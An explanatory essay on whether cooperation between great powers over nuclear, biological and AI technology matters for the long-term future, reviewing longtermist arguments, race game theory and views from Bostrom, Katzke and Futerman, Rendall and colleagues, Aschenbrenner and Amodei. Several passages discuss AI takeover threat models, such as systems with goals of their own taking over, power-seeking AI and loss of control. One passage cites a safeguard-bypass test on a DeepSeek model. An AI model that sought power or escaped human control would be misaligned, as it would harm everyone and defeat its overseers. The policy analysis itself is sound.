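# Does the long-term future depend on cooperation between major powers over technology?

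## What the question asks

Great powers are states that can project military and economic force across the world. Today the term mainly refers to the United States and China; during the Cold War it referred to the United States and the Soviet Union. These states compete over technologies that can do harm far beyond their borders, such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They have sometimes cooperated on them too, by warning each other of accidents or agreeing to limit what each may build. Philosophers, political scientists and AI researchers disagree about how much this cooperation matters for humanity's long-term prospects. Some think few things matter more. Others put more weight on who develops a technology first, technical safety work or domestic law, and some fear the consequences of very close cooperation.

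### Why judge by the very long term

Much of the debate takes place among people who accept longtermism, the view that making the far future go well should be a particular concern today. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defends the stronger thesis that effects on the far future are the most important feature of present actions. It takes the far future to begin about a century after a decision. The moral premise, stated in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley), is that an event matters just as much whenever it happens.

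Greaves and MacAskill put the expected number of future beings at 10²⁴ or more, largely because they don't rule out settlement beyond Earth or conscious computer minds. Without those possibilities, their estimate is still 10¹⁴, or a hundred trillion. At that figure, cutting the chance of near-term extinction by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) is worth a million lives.

Greaves and MacAskill accept that the effects of many present decisions fade, so those decisions can do little for people a thousand years away. But they argue that the effects don't fade when an action shifts the odds between a good persistent state and a bad one. A persistent state is a condition that tends to last for an extremely long time once the world enters it. Extinction is the clearest case. Another is a world under the permanent control of a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people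 in nearly every intellectual task, or of a dictator who uses one. For AI, they list technical safety research and policy work towards a cooperative approach between countries and companies as work that could shift those odds.

The argument's proponents acknowledge that it may depend on giving tiny probabilities of enormous benefits their full weight, which many people refuse to do. But the question of great-power cooperation matters even without this argument. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, reported that people who had studied the matter typically put the total risk of an existential catastrophe this century at 10 to 20%, but warned that such estimates rest heavily on subjective judgement. A risk anywhere near that size would matter a great deal to people now alive.

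Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or a drastic and permanent loss of its potential. The definition says "premature" because, as Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will die out eventually anyway. The second half of the definition covers futures in which people survive, such as one where civilisation collapses and never recovers, or one where it acquires mature technology but permanently uses it badly. To show how existential catastrophes differ from ordinary disasters, Bostrom borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, contrary to what most people think, because only the second war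 removes all the history that might have followed.

A risk factor raises existential risk by making other dangers worse. Smoking is a similar factor in medicine, since it kills by causing cancer and heart disease. Hostility between great powers may work the same way. Even without killing anyone directly, it could make nuclear war more likely, revive interest in biological weapons, or lead an AI developer to skip a month of testing.

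### Bostrom's signposts

In the lecture *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) argued that someone who wants to improve the far future can follow a sensible argument to a conclusion and then meet a further consideration that reverses it. He called these crucial considerations, and compared finding one to a hiker discovering that the compass needle has come loose.

Bostrom's example was funding for nanotechnology, meaning manufacturing at the molecular scale. It promises better medicine and cleaner energy, so responsible people should fund it. It could also produce new weapons of mass destruction, so they should not. But somebody will probably develop it anyway, and if responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will develop it first, so responsible people should fund it. Yet if they are already ahead, more money only brings the danger sooner and leaves less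 time to prepare. Bostrom added several more steps and saw no reason to think he had reached the last one. Arguments about AI and China often follow the same course, and many end at whichever step supports the speaker's position.

Bostrom took his partial remedy from chess programs, which cannot calculate every line to the end of the game. They look some moves ahead and then score the position by rough features such as material and the safety of the king. He wanted similar features for the long-run future, scored by whether they make an existential catastrophe less likely. He proposed three broad ones, all of which the best possible world would have: very advanced technology, great insight into how to use it, and enough coordination that nobody uses it for war.

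More technology, coordination or insight is not necessarily good now. Bostrom started from his "technological completion conjecture", which is that people will eventually obtain every important capability that is possible unless research effectively stops. If so, the real choice is what to develop first. A world might handle a dangerous technology well if it already had coordination and insight, but it might not survive to acquire them if the technology came first. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom compared invention to repeatedly drawing from an urn. One draw might be a cheap, easily made means of mass destruction with no defence against it. The atomic bomb could have been such an invention, but luckily it needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are rare and expensive to make.

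Bostrom moved from these broad features to what he called signposts, meaning quantities where we can say with some confidence whether more would be better. People must be able to tell whether an action moves towards a good signpost, and they must have strong reason to believe that this is the right direction. He wanted slower progress in computer hardware, somewhat slower progress in AI, and faster progress on methods for controlling AI. He could not tell whether more economic growth would be better. He said only "Looks good" about international peace and cooperation.

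That is thin support for a large claim, since Bostrom called the list very tentative and gave no argument for this entry beyond the earlier remark about war. He also set aside leverage, meaning how much a given amount of effort can change something, and asked whether one would want more of each thing "if we could get it for free".

Another entry on the list, a long lead for the first team to develop advanced AI, can conflict with cooperation. Bostrom wanted this lead to last many years if possible, so that the team could slow down near the end and add safety measures. Cooperation and a long lead can both be desirable, but a leader that shares its research gives up some of its lead, and one that guards it gives its rival a reason to hurry. The same tension appears in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020), which raises the concern that competing developers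 would abandon caution. It suggests stronger institutions and norms of cooperation, but also favouring paths that give one actor enough power to stabilise the world if coordination fails.

### Three claims that people run together

When someone calls great-power cooperation a critical factor for the future, they may be making any of three claims.

- Value: more cooperation would be better than less. Bostrom's signpost goes this far and no further.
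- Sensitivity: the outcome depends heavily on how much cooperation there is, so that a world with more of it faces a much lower existential risk.
- Leverage: some person, foundation or government can increase cooperation by a useful amount at a reasonable cost.

A simple product shows how they fit together:

*risk reduction per unit of effort = (added cooperation per unit of effort) × (risk reduction per unit of added cooperation)*

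The question of value is whether the last term is positive, and the question of sensitivity is how large it is. The term before it is leverage over cooperation. If either term is close to zero, the product is too, even if the other is large.

Sensitivity and leverage can differ widely, as asteroid defence shows. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate that the remaining chance of a collision with an asteroid 10 kilometres or more across is 1 in 150 million over the next century, so the future as a whole is not very sensitive to asteroid defence. Yet a modest effort achieved a lot. By 2012 a NASA survey costing $71 million had tracked more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least one kilometre wide. Relations between the United States and China could well be the opposite case, with a great deal depending on them and very little that an outsider can do to change them.

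Sensitivity also varies with the technology. Bostrom noted that any state with a space industry could build an asteroid defence alone, whereas managing the climate may need most industrial countries. Ending an arms race or giving up a dangerous line of research may need every state, because a single defector could undo the benefit. If so, more cooperation may achieve little until the last capable state joins.

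Calling cooperation a "critical factor" can mean that the long-term future would differ greatly depending on whether it happens (sensitivity), or that people can do much to bring it about (leverage). The two claims need different evidence. Formal models of races and the history of arms agreements help assess sensitivity. To assess leverage, we need to know who has managed to bring such agreements about and what it took.

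### Degrees of cooperation

Agreements to cooperate over technology vary widely in how much they require of the parties. The least demanding require only that countries warn each other. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. Neither had to give up any warheads, and both had an obvious interest in preventing an accident from being mistaken for an attack.

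Shared safety research requires more, because specialists have to show one another some of their methods. In the 1990s American weapons laboratories and Russian nuclear institutes worked together on sensors, seals and accounting methods to protect plutonium and enriched uranium from theft.

With mutual limits, each side gives up something it could otherwise build and needs a way to verify that the other has done the same. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, for example, restricted American and Soviet defences against missiles. Joint development is the closest form of cooperation. China, the United States and Russia are members of ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in France, along with the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea.

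Proposals for AI cover much the same range. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) lists common safety standards, verification, controls on computing power, a single international project to build superintelligence, and a worldwide moratorium on building it. Evidence that governments can manage one of these is weak evidence that they can manage another. For example, a hotline for AI accidents could succeed without making a joint project more likely.

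### The security dilemma and two games

The security dilemma partly explains why there isn't more cooperation, even if it looks good to nearly everyone. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) traces the term to the political scientist John Herz in 1950. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gave the standard account, which is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Bars on a house's windows protect the owner without threatening anyone, but before the First World War, any navy strong enough to protect Britain's shipping could also cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies. When Germany built its own fleet, British ministers saw it as a threat to Britain. In Jervis's judgement, they were partly right but overlooked how threatening their own navy looked to Germany.

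Two simple games show what can happen when the United States and China each choose whether to race for a technology or hold back. Each country ranks the four possible results from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The first number in each cell is the American ranking and the second is the Chinese.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would most like to race while the other holds back:

| Prisoner's dilemma | China restrains | China races |
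|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. The United States therefore does better by racing whatever China does, and the same is true for China. So both race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back.

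In a trust dilemma, which Jervis calls the Stag Hunt, mutual restraint is everyone's first choice:

| Trust dilemma | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| United States races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now each side prefers to match the other, so the United States will hold back if China does and race if China races. Both holding back and both racing are the game's two equilibria, meaning pairs of choices from which neither side gains by switching alone.

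Treating the rankings as amounts shows how confident each side needs to be. Let *p* be the probability that the other side restrains itself. In the trust dilemma, restraint is worth 1 + 3*p* on average and racing 2 + *p*, so restraint is the better choice once *p* exceeds one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, restraint is worth 1 + 2*p* and racing 2 + 2*p*, so racing is better by the same margin at every value of *p*. For a race to superintelligence, Katzke and Futerman use payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. With those payoffs, restraint is the better choice once *p* exceeds one ninth. This is why they think verification could be enough even if it is far from perfect.

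Which game governments are in depends on how they rank the outcomes, so their beliefs about the dangers of a race matter as much as the dangers themselves. Katzke and Futerman favour the trust dilemma as a model for superintelligence because they think even the winner of a race would face three dangers: an attack by a rival trying to stop the project, loss of control over the system, and a concentration of power at home that democracy might not survive. But a government that expects to win, keep control of what it builds and stay free afterwards may most prefer to race while its rival holds back, and then it faces a prisoner's dilemma.

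A trust dilemma can also end badly when neither side is greedy. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. It would hold back if it put the Chinese figure below 10%. Jervis adds that leaders cannot bind their successors, so a state may doubt a rival's future restraint even when it trusts the present government. But he also notes that a prisoner's dilemma becomes more like a Stag Hunt when the players expect to repeat it indefinitely, because a side that cheats now may lose later cooperation. This gives some hope for arms control, where states face the choice again each year, but less if the first state to build a technology gains such a large advantage that there is no next round.

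There are four competing views about cooperation between the major powers. The first is that it is critical, because states that race will neglect safety and may go to war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that unless the superpowers work together, AI itself could win. The second view relies on a responsible leader being far enough ahead of less careful rivals to slow down when the danger is greatest. The third is that technical safety work, domestic rules or the nature of the technology will decide the outcome, largely regardless of what the US and China agree. The fourth is that close cooperation could do lasting harm through lock-in, in which a regime or a set of values becomes permanent. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives the example of a world government that prevents extinction but imposes lasting authoritarian control.

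## The view that cooperation is critical

People who think great-power cooperation is critical believe that rivalry makes dangerous technologies more dangerous than they would otherwise be. They give four main reasons:

- Rivals cut safety work to get ahead.
- Hostile states are more likely to turn a technology into a weapon.
- Secrecy stops developers from sharing what they know about safety.
- Some dangers, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody can control, would harm every country no matter which one released them.

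Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering in the far future, made an early version of this argument about AI in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013). He expected governments to take over the development of advanced AI because he doubted a powerful country's military would leave it in private hands indefinitely. He thought a race between the United States and China was a reasonable possibility, and he assumed whoever built the first general AI could take over the world. Greater hostility would then make each government more willing to skimp on safety and to use AI as a weapon.

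Hostility would also reduce the chance of an AI that serves all of humanity. AI safety researchers had suggested giving a powerful system the values that people would hold after long reflection. Tomasik imagined Americans in a cold war refusing to include the Chinese among those people. Companies still build the leading systems, but his argument holds as long as governments care a great deal about who builds the most powerful AI first.

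Tomasik thought that races generally speed up innovation, which is good when the product is useful and safe, but that general AI was not safe and was unlikely to become safe quickly. He still suspected that technical safety research had higher expected value than work on cooperation, and he cited Ted Greenwood's 1986 finding that no arms agreement had stopped the United States from pursuing a technology it wanted.

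### Safety, secrecy and shared danger

Even a selfish developer has a reason to spend something on safety, because control of a ruined world is worth little. But a developer who neglects safety keeps the whole advantage of speed while everyone shares the danger, so a race produces less safety than the racers would choose if they decided together. *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, presents this reasoning along with an objection from the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, who doubted that safety and capability are separate in practice. If customers prefer reliable systems, or if AI has to work closely with people to be useful, competition could reward safety. That is plausible for precautions that improve the product, but much less plausible for a year's delay to finish testing, which few customers would notice and a rival could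 use to catch up.

Supporters of racing also reply that researchers learn to control powerful AI mainly by studying it, so a slowdown delays safety work too. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) respond that racing gives researchers less time to study each generation of systems. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work.) If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long with each generation before the next one replaces it, so they will have done less safety work by the time AI reaches any given level. This assumes that the amount of safety work per month stays the same. AI systems could increase it by doing research themselves, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect racers to put most of that labour into capabilities and fending off rivals.

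They also argue that much safety research is useful only to a developer that can stop. They borrow a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as a developer's most capable system stays below the level of capability the developer knows how to handle. Tests can show that the next system will cross that level, but the warning is useless if competition makes a pause impossible.

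The argument from secrecy is weaker. Bostrom warned in his book that competing teams would not share insights about controlling AI. Tomasik pointed out that they would not share insights about making it more capable either, so secrecy slows AI development as well as making it less safe. He wrote that the net effect "isn't clear to me". That depends partly on which kind of knowledge leaks. Spies have more reason to steal a rival's best model than its safety tests, and if they succeed, secrecy holds back safety more than capability.

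Governments can also choose what to share. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall and two co-authors, offers this as a model for AI, since no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. The example is encouraging, but it also shows that fierce rivals can share safety knowledge without first ending their rivalry.

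The argument from shared danger relies on what Bostrom calls the unilateralist's curse. When many actors can each release something harmful, the least cautious one decides for everybody. If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of releasing something harmful, the chance that at least one does is about 40%, compared with just under 10% for two developers. A survey that Rendall and colleagues cite counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries in 2020, which would suggest that an agreement between two governments is not enough. But Katzke and Futerman think that only rich states with control over AI laboratories, data centres and chip factories could build the first superintelligence. If so, the United States and China could together remove most of the danger, at least until the technology becomes cheaper.

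### A race that defeats its own purpose

Many supporters of an American race to superintelligence accept that it is dangerous and conclude that the United States must build it first. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended developing AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project. Katzke and Futerman replied the following month, granting their opponents' assumptions and trying to show that these lead to the opposite conclusion.

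Katzke and Futerman grant that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. For the advantage to be decisive, superintelligence must bring a sudden leap in military power, because rivals could keep pace with gradual progress. It must also be able to defeat a nuclear deterrent. They argue that anyone who accepts these assumptions should expect three dangers.

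A race to build superintelligence could lead to war. A Chinese government that saw an American project about to neutralise its deterrent would have reason to attack the data centres or chip factories first. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope that Washington would not risk a nuclear war in response. China might not attack if it did not understand what superintelligence meant, but then there would be no race to win. The United States could try to hide the project, but the construction and electricity use would probably reveal it. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but that would mean a race so close that neither side had time for safety. Better security could stop China from stealing the American system and erasing the lead, but it would also give China more reason to attack. In one war game about such a race, players who had fallen behind regularly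 resorted to direct military conflict.

Loss of control is another risk. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is in general, but they argue that it is both more likely and worse if the racers are right that the technology would give a decisive advantage. A system that powerful could defeat every army and every other AI system, so nobody could stop it if it acted against human wishes. The sudden leap that made the advantage decisive would also leave researchers little time to adapt control methods they had tested only on weaker systems.

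The last danger is a coup at home. It would be much easier to carry out because the few people in command of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. An American victory could therefore end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

This argument is strong against anyone who wants to race for a decisive advantage. It is weaker against the more common view in Washington, which Katzke and Futerman describe as wanting to keep a general technological lead over China. A government can want better AI than its rival without believing that one invention will give it a decisive advantage.

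### How much trust would be enough

How imperfect verification could be in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma depends on two quantities. Let *a* be how much better mutual restraint is than racing alone, and *b* how much better it is to race than to hold back when the other side is racing. Restraint is then the better choice when the probability *p* that the other side holds back satisfies

*p* > *b* / (*a* + *b*)

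With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, *a* is 8 and *b* is 1, so the threshold is one ninth. If a government values racing alone at 9 rather than 2, *a* falls to 1 and the threshold rises to one half. If it instead values holding back alone at −20 rather than 0, *b* rises to 21 and the threshold becomes 72%. The second change is a serious possibility, because Katzke and Futerman assume that a state sees being at a rival's mercy as a worst case. Their threshold is low because they treat a race as nearly as bad. A government that agreed would need only modest verification, while one that feared defeat much more than a race would want far stronger verification.

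Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also take this view, but they begin with a prisoner's dilemma. In the version used by supporters of racing, a country gets a payoff of 4 for racing alone, 3 if both countries hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 for holding back alone. After counting the risks, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for both racing from 2 to 1. That change alone cannot make restraint the better choice, since a country whose rival holds back still gets 4 by racing and only 3 by also holding back.

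They therefore add two arguments. The first is that a country's choice influences its rival's. Suppose China will hold back with probability *p* if the United States holds back and with probability *q* if the United States races. Restraint is worth 3*p* to the United States and racing is worth 1 + 3*q*, so restraint is better if it raises the chance of Chinese restraint by more than about 33 percentage points. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against putting much weight on the exact numbers, but their argument may require an influence about this large.

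They also argue that the prize may be smaller than it looks. A slight lead might not allow domination, and a rival can shorten a long lead through theft or sabotage. They reported in 2025 that experts generally placed AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where a company at level five can stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. This makes racing less attractive, but it also weakens Katzke and Futerman's warning about war, because China has less reason to bomb data centres over an advantage it expects to erase. Advocates of cooperation can argue that the prize is too dangerous to pursue or too small to be worth pursuing, but each argument somewhat weakens the other.

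The appeal to self-interest has become common. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), makes a similar argument in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (GCSP, 2026). He thinks that a shared perception of threat may be enough to get the two rivals to negotiate, and he supports a light agreement on definitions of extreme risks, minimum safeguards and joint responses. His precedents include action on the ozone layer, infectious disease and nuclear proliferation. Nuclear proliferation is the most relevant to an AI race, because it is the only one that involved weapons that might let a country that cheated dominate the others. A shared fear gives both governments a reason to want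 an agreement, but each must still believe that the other will keep it.

### Being overtaken, provoking a war, losing control

In October 2026, when President Trump was declaring that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", Rendall and colleagues warned that an AI race would expose the United States to three dangers: China could overtake it, the contest could provoke a war, or humanity could lose control of AI. Earlier arms races also carried the risks of defeat and war, but the risk that the weapon itself could take over is new.

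Their account of war differs from Katzke and Futerman's. They doubt that either power would attack just to stop the other's AI project. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not eliminate the programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. Still, they think a government might take the risk if it could see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself. They compare this to the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy later put the chance that the crisis would lead to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two.

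Rendall and colleagues also describe several ways a race could lead to war by mistake. Nobody can reliably measure AI's military value the way inspectors can count missiles, so both sides might believe they would win. A secret cyberattack could disable a government's forces without its knowledge. And a state that feared a sudden strike might let machines decide when to launch, a step with a precedent in the Soviet "dead hand" system. Uncertainty about who has a decisive advantage is enough to create these risks, even if nobody has one, so they remain even if winning the race would bring little advantage, as some object.

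On loss of control, Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Such systems need not be superintelligent or beyond human control, so the figure does not measure the chance of catastrophe. They argue only that the danger is credible and that a race makes it worse by taking time and money from safety research and rewarding whoever is least careful. Their doubts about preventive war make this problem harder to solve, because leaders who regard superintelligence as fiction are less likely to guard against it, even if they are also less likely to bomb a rival over it.

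Rendall and colleagues do not think China is clearly racing towards superintelligence. They see none of the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, and they note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips. They think American talk of a race could lead China to start racing. A friend of Tomasik's had similarly worried about publicising AI arms races, but Tomasik decided that the idea was already too well known to contain, and that governments would have more time to negotiate if they thought about the problem decades ahead. Public behaviour is limited evidence about a programme that a government might want to hide, but it is stronger evidence if Katzke and Futerman are right that nobody could hide one.

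Many of the steps that Rendall and colleagues recommend or discuss need no treaty. Any country can research safety, publish the results and favour technologies that help defenders more than attackers. They also want joint safety research, starting with more Chinese experts in existing international forums. They are less confident about limits on AI's capabilities, because better algorithms may eventually let many actors build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

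### Technologies that may need global governance

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) extended this reasoning well beyond AI. Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls its semi-anarchic default condition. He defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. In the semi-anarchic default condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, and no institution can reliably settle conflicts between states when their security is at stake. People and states also have a wide range of motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

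Biotechnology could make mass destruction too easy. Bostrom imagines a pathogen that five semi-skilled people could make in a year and that would kill billions after a single release. Somebody would probably release one within a few years. To prevent this, every state would have to watch its citizens closely enough to stop anyone who tried, and one state that refused would endanger all the others. Cooperation between the United States and China would help mainly if they could get all the other states to take part, and even then domestic police and laboratory inspectors would do most of the work.

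Other technologies could tempt states to strike first. Nuclear deterrence became more stable by the mid-1960s because each superpower could strike back after an attack, partly because the enemy could not find its submarines. Bostrom asks what would have happened if submarines had been easy to track, missiles easy to destroy and launches hard to detect. The side that struck first would have survived, or believed it would, and mutual fear could have led to war even if neither side wanted one. He thinks biological weapons, drone swarms, AI or atomically precise manufacturing could bring back this kind of instability.

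Atomically precise manufacturing is an advanced form of nanotechnology, and Tomasik had already discussed the danger of a nanotech race. States could develop nanotech weapons more secretly than nuclear ones. Cheap local production might also reduce trade and so remove one reason not to attack, though Tomasik suspected that countries would still want to trade knowledge about nanotech. He reported that defence received $460 million of the American government's $1.554 billion nanotechnology programme in 2008. The spending shows military interest, but the weapons that would make a first strike safe are hypothetical.

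Bostrom treats a race to superintelligence as another case where states face incentives to endanger everyone. The leader may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing to someone who will take greater risks. He imagines that Manhattan Project scientists had found a 1% chance that an atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to rule it out. Bostrom thinks they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. Katzke and Futerman quote Arthur Compton, one of the project's physicists, who said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. Both reactions are believable, so it matters a great deal who decides and how much they fear the enemy.

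Bostrom doubts that governments would have time to build institutions to control such a technology after it appears. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet several decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. *Superintelligence 28* also argues for starting early, because states may find it easier to agree on sharing the benefits before they know who will be ahead.

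Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. Much of the dispute is about which technologies are possible, because Bostrom defines a vulnerability as something that would probably devastate a world without strong policing or global governance. Once a technology like that exists, the need for policing or governance follows almost directly. The examples help readers imagine such a technology, but they are not evidence of how likely it is.

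### If AI turns out to be controllable

Loss of control does much of the work in the argument about AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum maintain that the case would survive without it. They list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad:

- AI systems with goals of their own take over.
- A person or group uses obedient AI to dominate the world.
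- A state starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
- Rapid changes weaken one institution after another until society collapses.
- Competition leads people to hand over power gradually to AI systems, even though each system does what its user wants.

If researchers learned to make every AI system do what its developer intends, that would prevent a takeover by disobedient AI but not the other four disasters. A race could plausibly make each of those four worse by leaving less time for laws and institutions to adapt. But most of them could stop far short of extinction or permanent ruin. To establish that cooperation is critical for the long-term future, its advocates would have to show that such a disaster would last, as a worldwide dictatorship might.

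Reliable control would also make victory more attractive, because the winner could expect to use its AI safely. In the trust calculation above, the value of racing alone goes up and *a* goes down. Once racing alone is worth more than mutual restraint, the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman could answer that war and the concentration of power at home would still make victory undesirable. The prospect of war gives both governments a reason to hold back. The concentration of power is a less dependable deterrent, because the leaders who decide whether to race may expect to hold that power.

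The case for cooperation on AI is strongest if losing control of AI is a serious danger and both governments know it. Loss of control would be a disaster for both, whereas domination by one power would be a disaster only for the other. If AI is easy to control, cooperation may still be valuable for preventing war, but the two sides would share fewer interests and find it harder to agree.

### Mutual restraint or cooperation in general

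Most of these arguments support specific agreements rather than closer relations in general, and such agreements don't require the two countries to build AI together. Katzke and Futerman want a treaty against building superintelligence, but they think a treaty covering all AI is unlikely to succeed because military and civilian uses are so hard to tell apart. The danger that rivals will cut corners is a reason to limit speed or require tests, while countries could address the danger from secrecy by sharing safety methods and keeping other research private.

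The danger from a new technology depends partly on how hostile the states involved are to each other. Bostrom remarks that a technology favouring the first to strike would be much less alarming if those states felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Tomasik made a similar point about AI, that there would be no point in racing if neither Americans nor Chinese cared which government won. Better relations would reduce many dangers at once, including ones that nobody has thought to address in a treaty. But they are much harder to bring about than an agreement on one technology, and the Cold War agreements show that states can sometimes limit weapons without such relations.

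Bostrom argues for global governance that can prevent great-power wars, stop arms races in weapons of mass destruction and regulate the most dangerous technologies. He does not think this requires states to cooperate on many other issues, or even that the arrangement must be voluntary. Under his hypothesis, a single superpower able to impose safeguards on everyone else in an emergency would be enough.

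## The view that a responsible leader matters more

Many Americans who work on AI policy would accept a single dominant power as long as it was a democracy. They think the long-term future depends less on whether rivals reach agreement than on who is ahead when AI becomes powerful enough to decide wars or keep a government in office permanently. They expect a liberal democracy, or a coalition of them, with a long lead to have time to make its systems safe, the strength to deter attacks, and the leverage to get other countries to accept rules. Few reject cooperation with China outright, but they think it will come more easily once China is clearly behind.

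Bostrom's signposts included international cooperation and a long lead for the first developer, so a person can consistently want both. But Bostrom valued the lead because it would let the front-runner slow down, and it is not obvious that a real front-runner would do so.

### Aschenbrenner's case for winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, gave the best-known version of the argument in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024). He expected AI systems to take over AI research and improve themselves so quickly that a small lead would become a huge military advantage. He compared a lead of one to three years to the advantage the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991, when it won the ground war in 100 hours. He also feared that a dictator with superintelligence could rule forever.

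Aschenbrenner argued that a comfortable lead would make development safer because the leader could use part of it for safety work. A developer two years ahead could spend six months on alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend) and still finish first, which a developer only two months ahead could not do. He also argued that once the United States was clearly winning, it could negotiate from a strong position and oversee an international safety regime.

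*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall and colleagues, questions the plan's assumption that the United States could reach superintelligence without China starting a preventive war. It also questions whether Washington could then intimidate Beijing into accepting its terms, or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government with tolerable losses. And an American monopoly could help a dictator at home as easily as it could stop one abroad. The first assumption is the hardest for Aschenbrenner to defend, given Katzke and Futerman's warning about preventive attack.

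### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he imagines a data centre that does the work of 100 million geniuses. A government could assign ten million of them to military strategy, ten million to making drones and ten million to intelligence. He thinks a country just three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

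Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would share advanced chips and the machines that make them, and deny both to adversaries. Members would coordinate their safety rules, defend one another, and refuse to use AI for repression. The coalition would begin with countries that already share these values and admit others that meet its standards. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join. If it doesn't, he thinks the coalition would put democracies in the strongest position to "contain and outcompete" repressive governments.

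The plan therefore includes a great deal of cooperation, but mostly among allies. China is the most important potential member and could join in principle. But it is one of the least likely to accept the terms, because its government would first have to give up methods of control that it may consider essential to its survival.

The idea has support outside the company. In December 2024, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, urged the United States to work with its allies to secure a democratic advantage in frontier AI. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was a co-author.

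Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes what a long lead might achieve. In its favourable scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones in 2028. Democracies use the time to set rules and strengthen their computer networks, their advantage deters aggression, and Washington is better able to persuade Beijing to cooperate on AI governance. In the unfavourable scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind. American and Chinese companies then feel pressure to release systems without adequate testing, and governments hesitate to regulate them for fear of falling behind. Anthropic therefore accepts that close races are dangerous, and wants to avoid one by extending the American lead.

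The company also argues that Chinese developers are less careful. It reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In an American government test using a common technique for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. This is good evidence of a difference in protection against misuse, but much weaker evidence about who would keep control of a superintelligence, which is a different technical problem.

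Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. That is a reason to want evidence from other sources, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

The Trump administration also wants to stay ahead. Trump has said that the United States is "leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so". His administration has announced that it wants "global AI dominance", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has warned that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. Little in these statements suggests that the government would use a lead to slow down. In September 2026, NPR reported that Trump was playing down calls for an AI slowdown.

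### What Amodei now says about China

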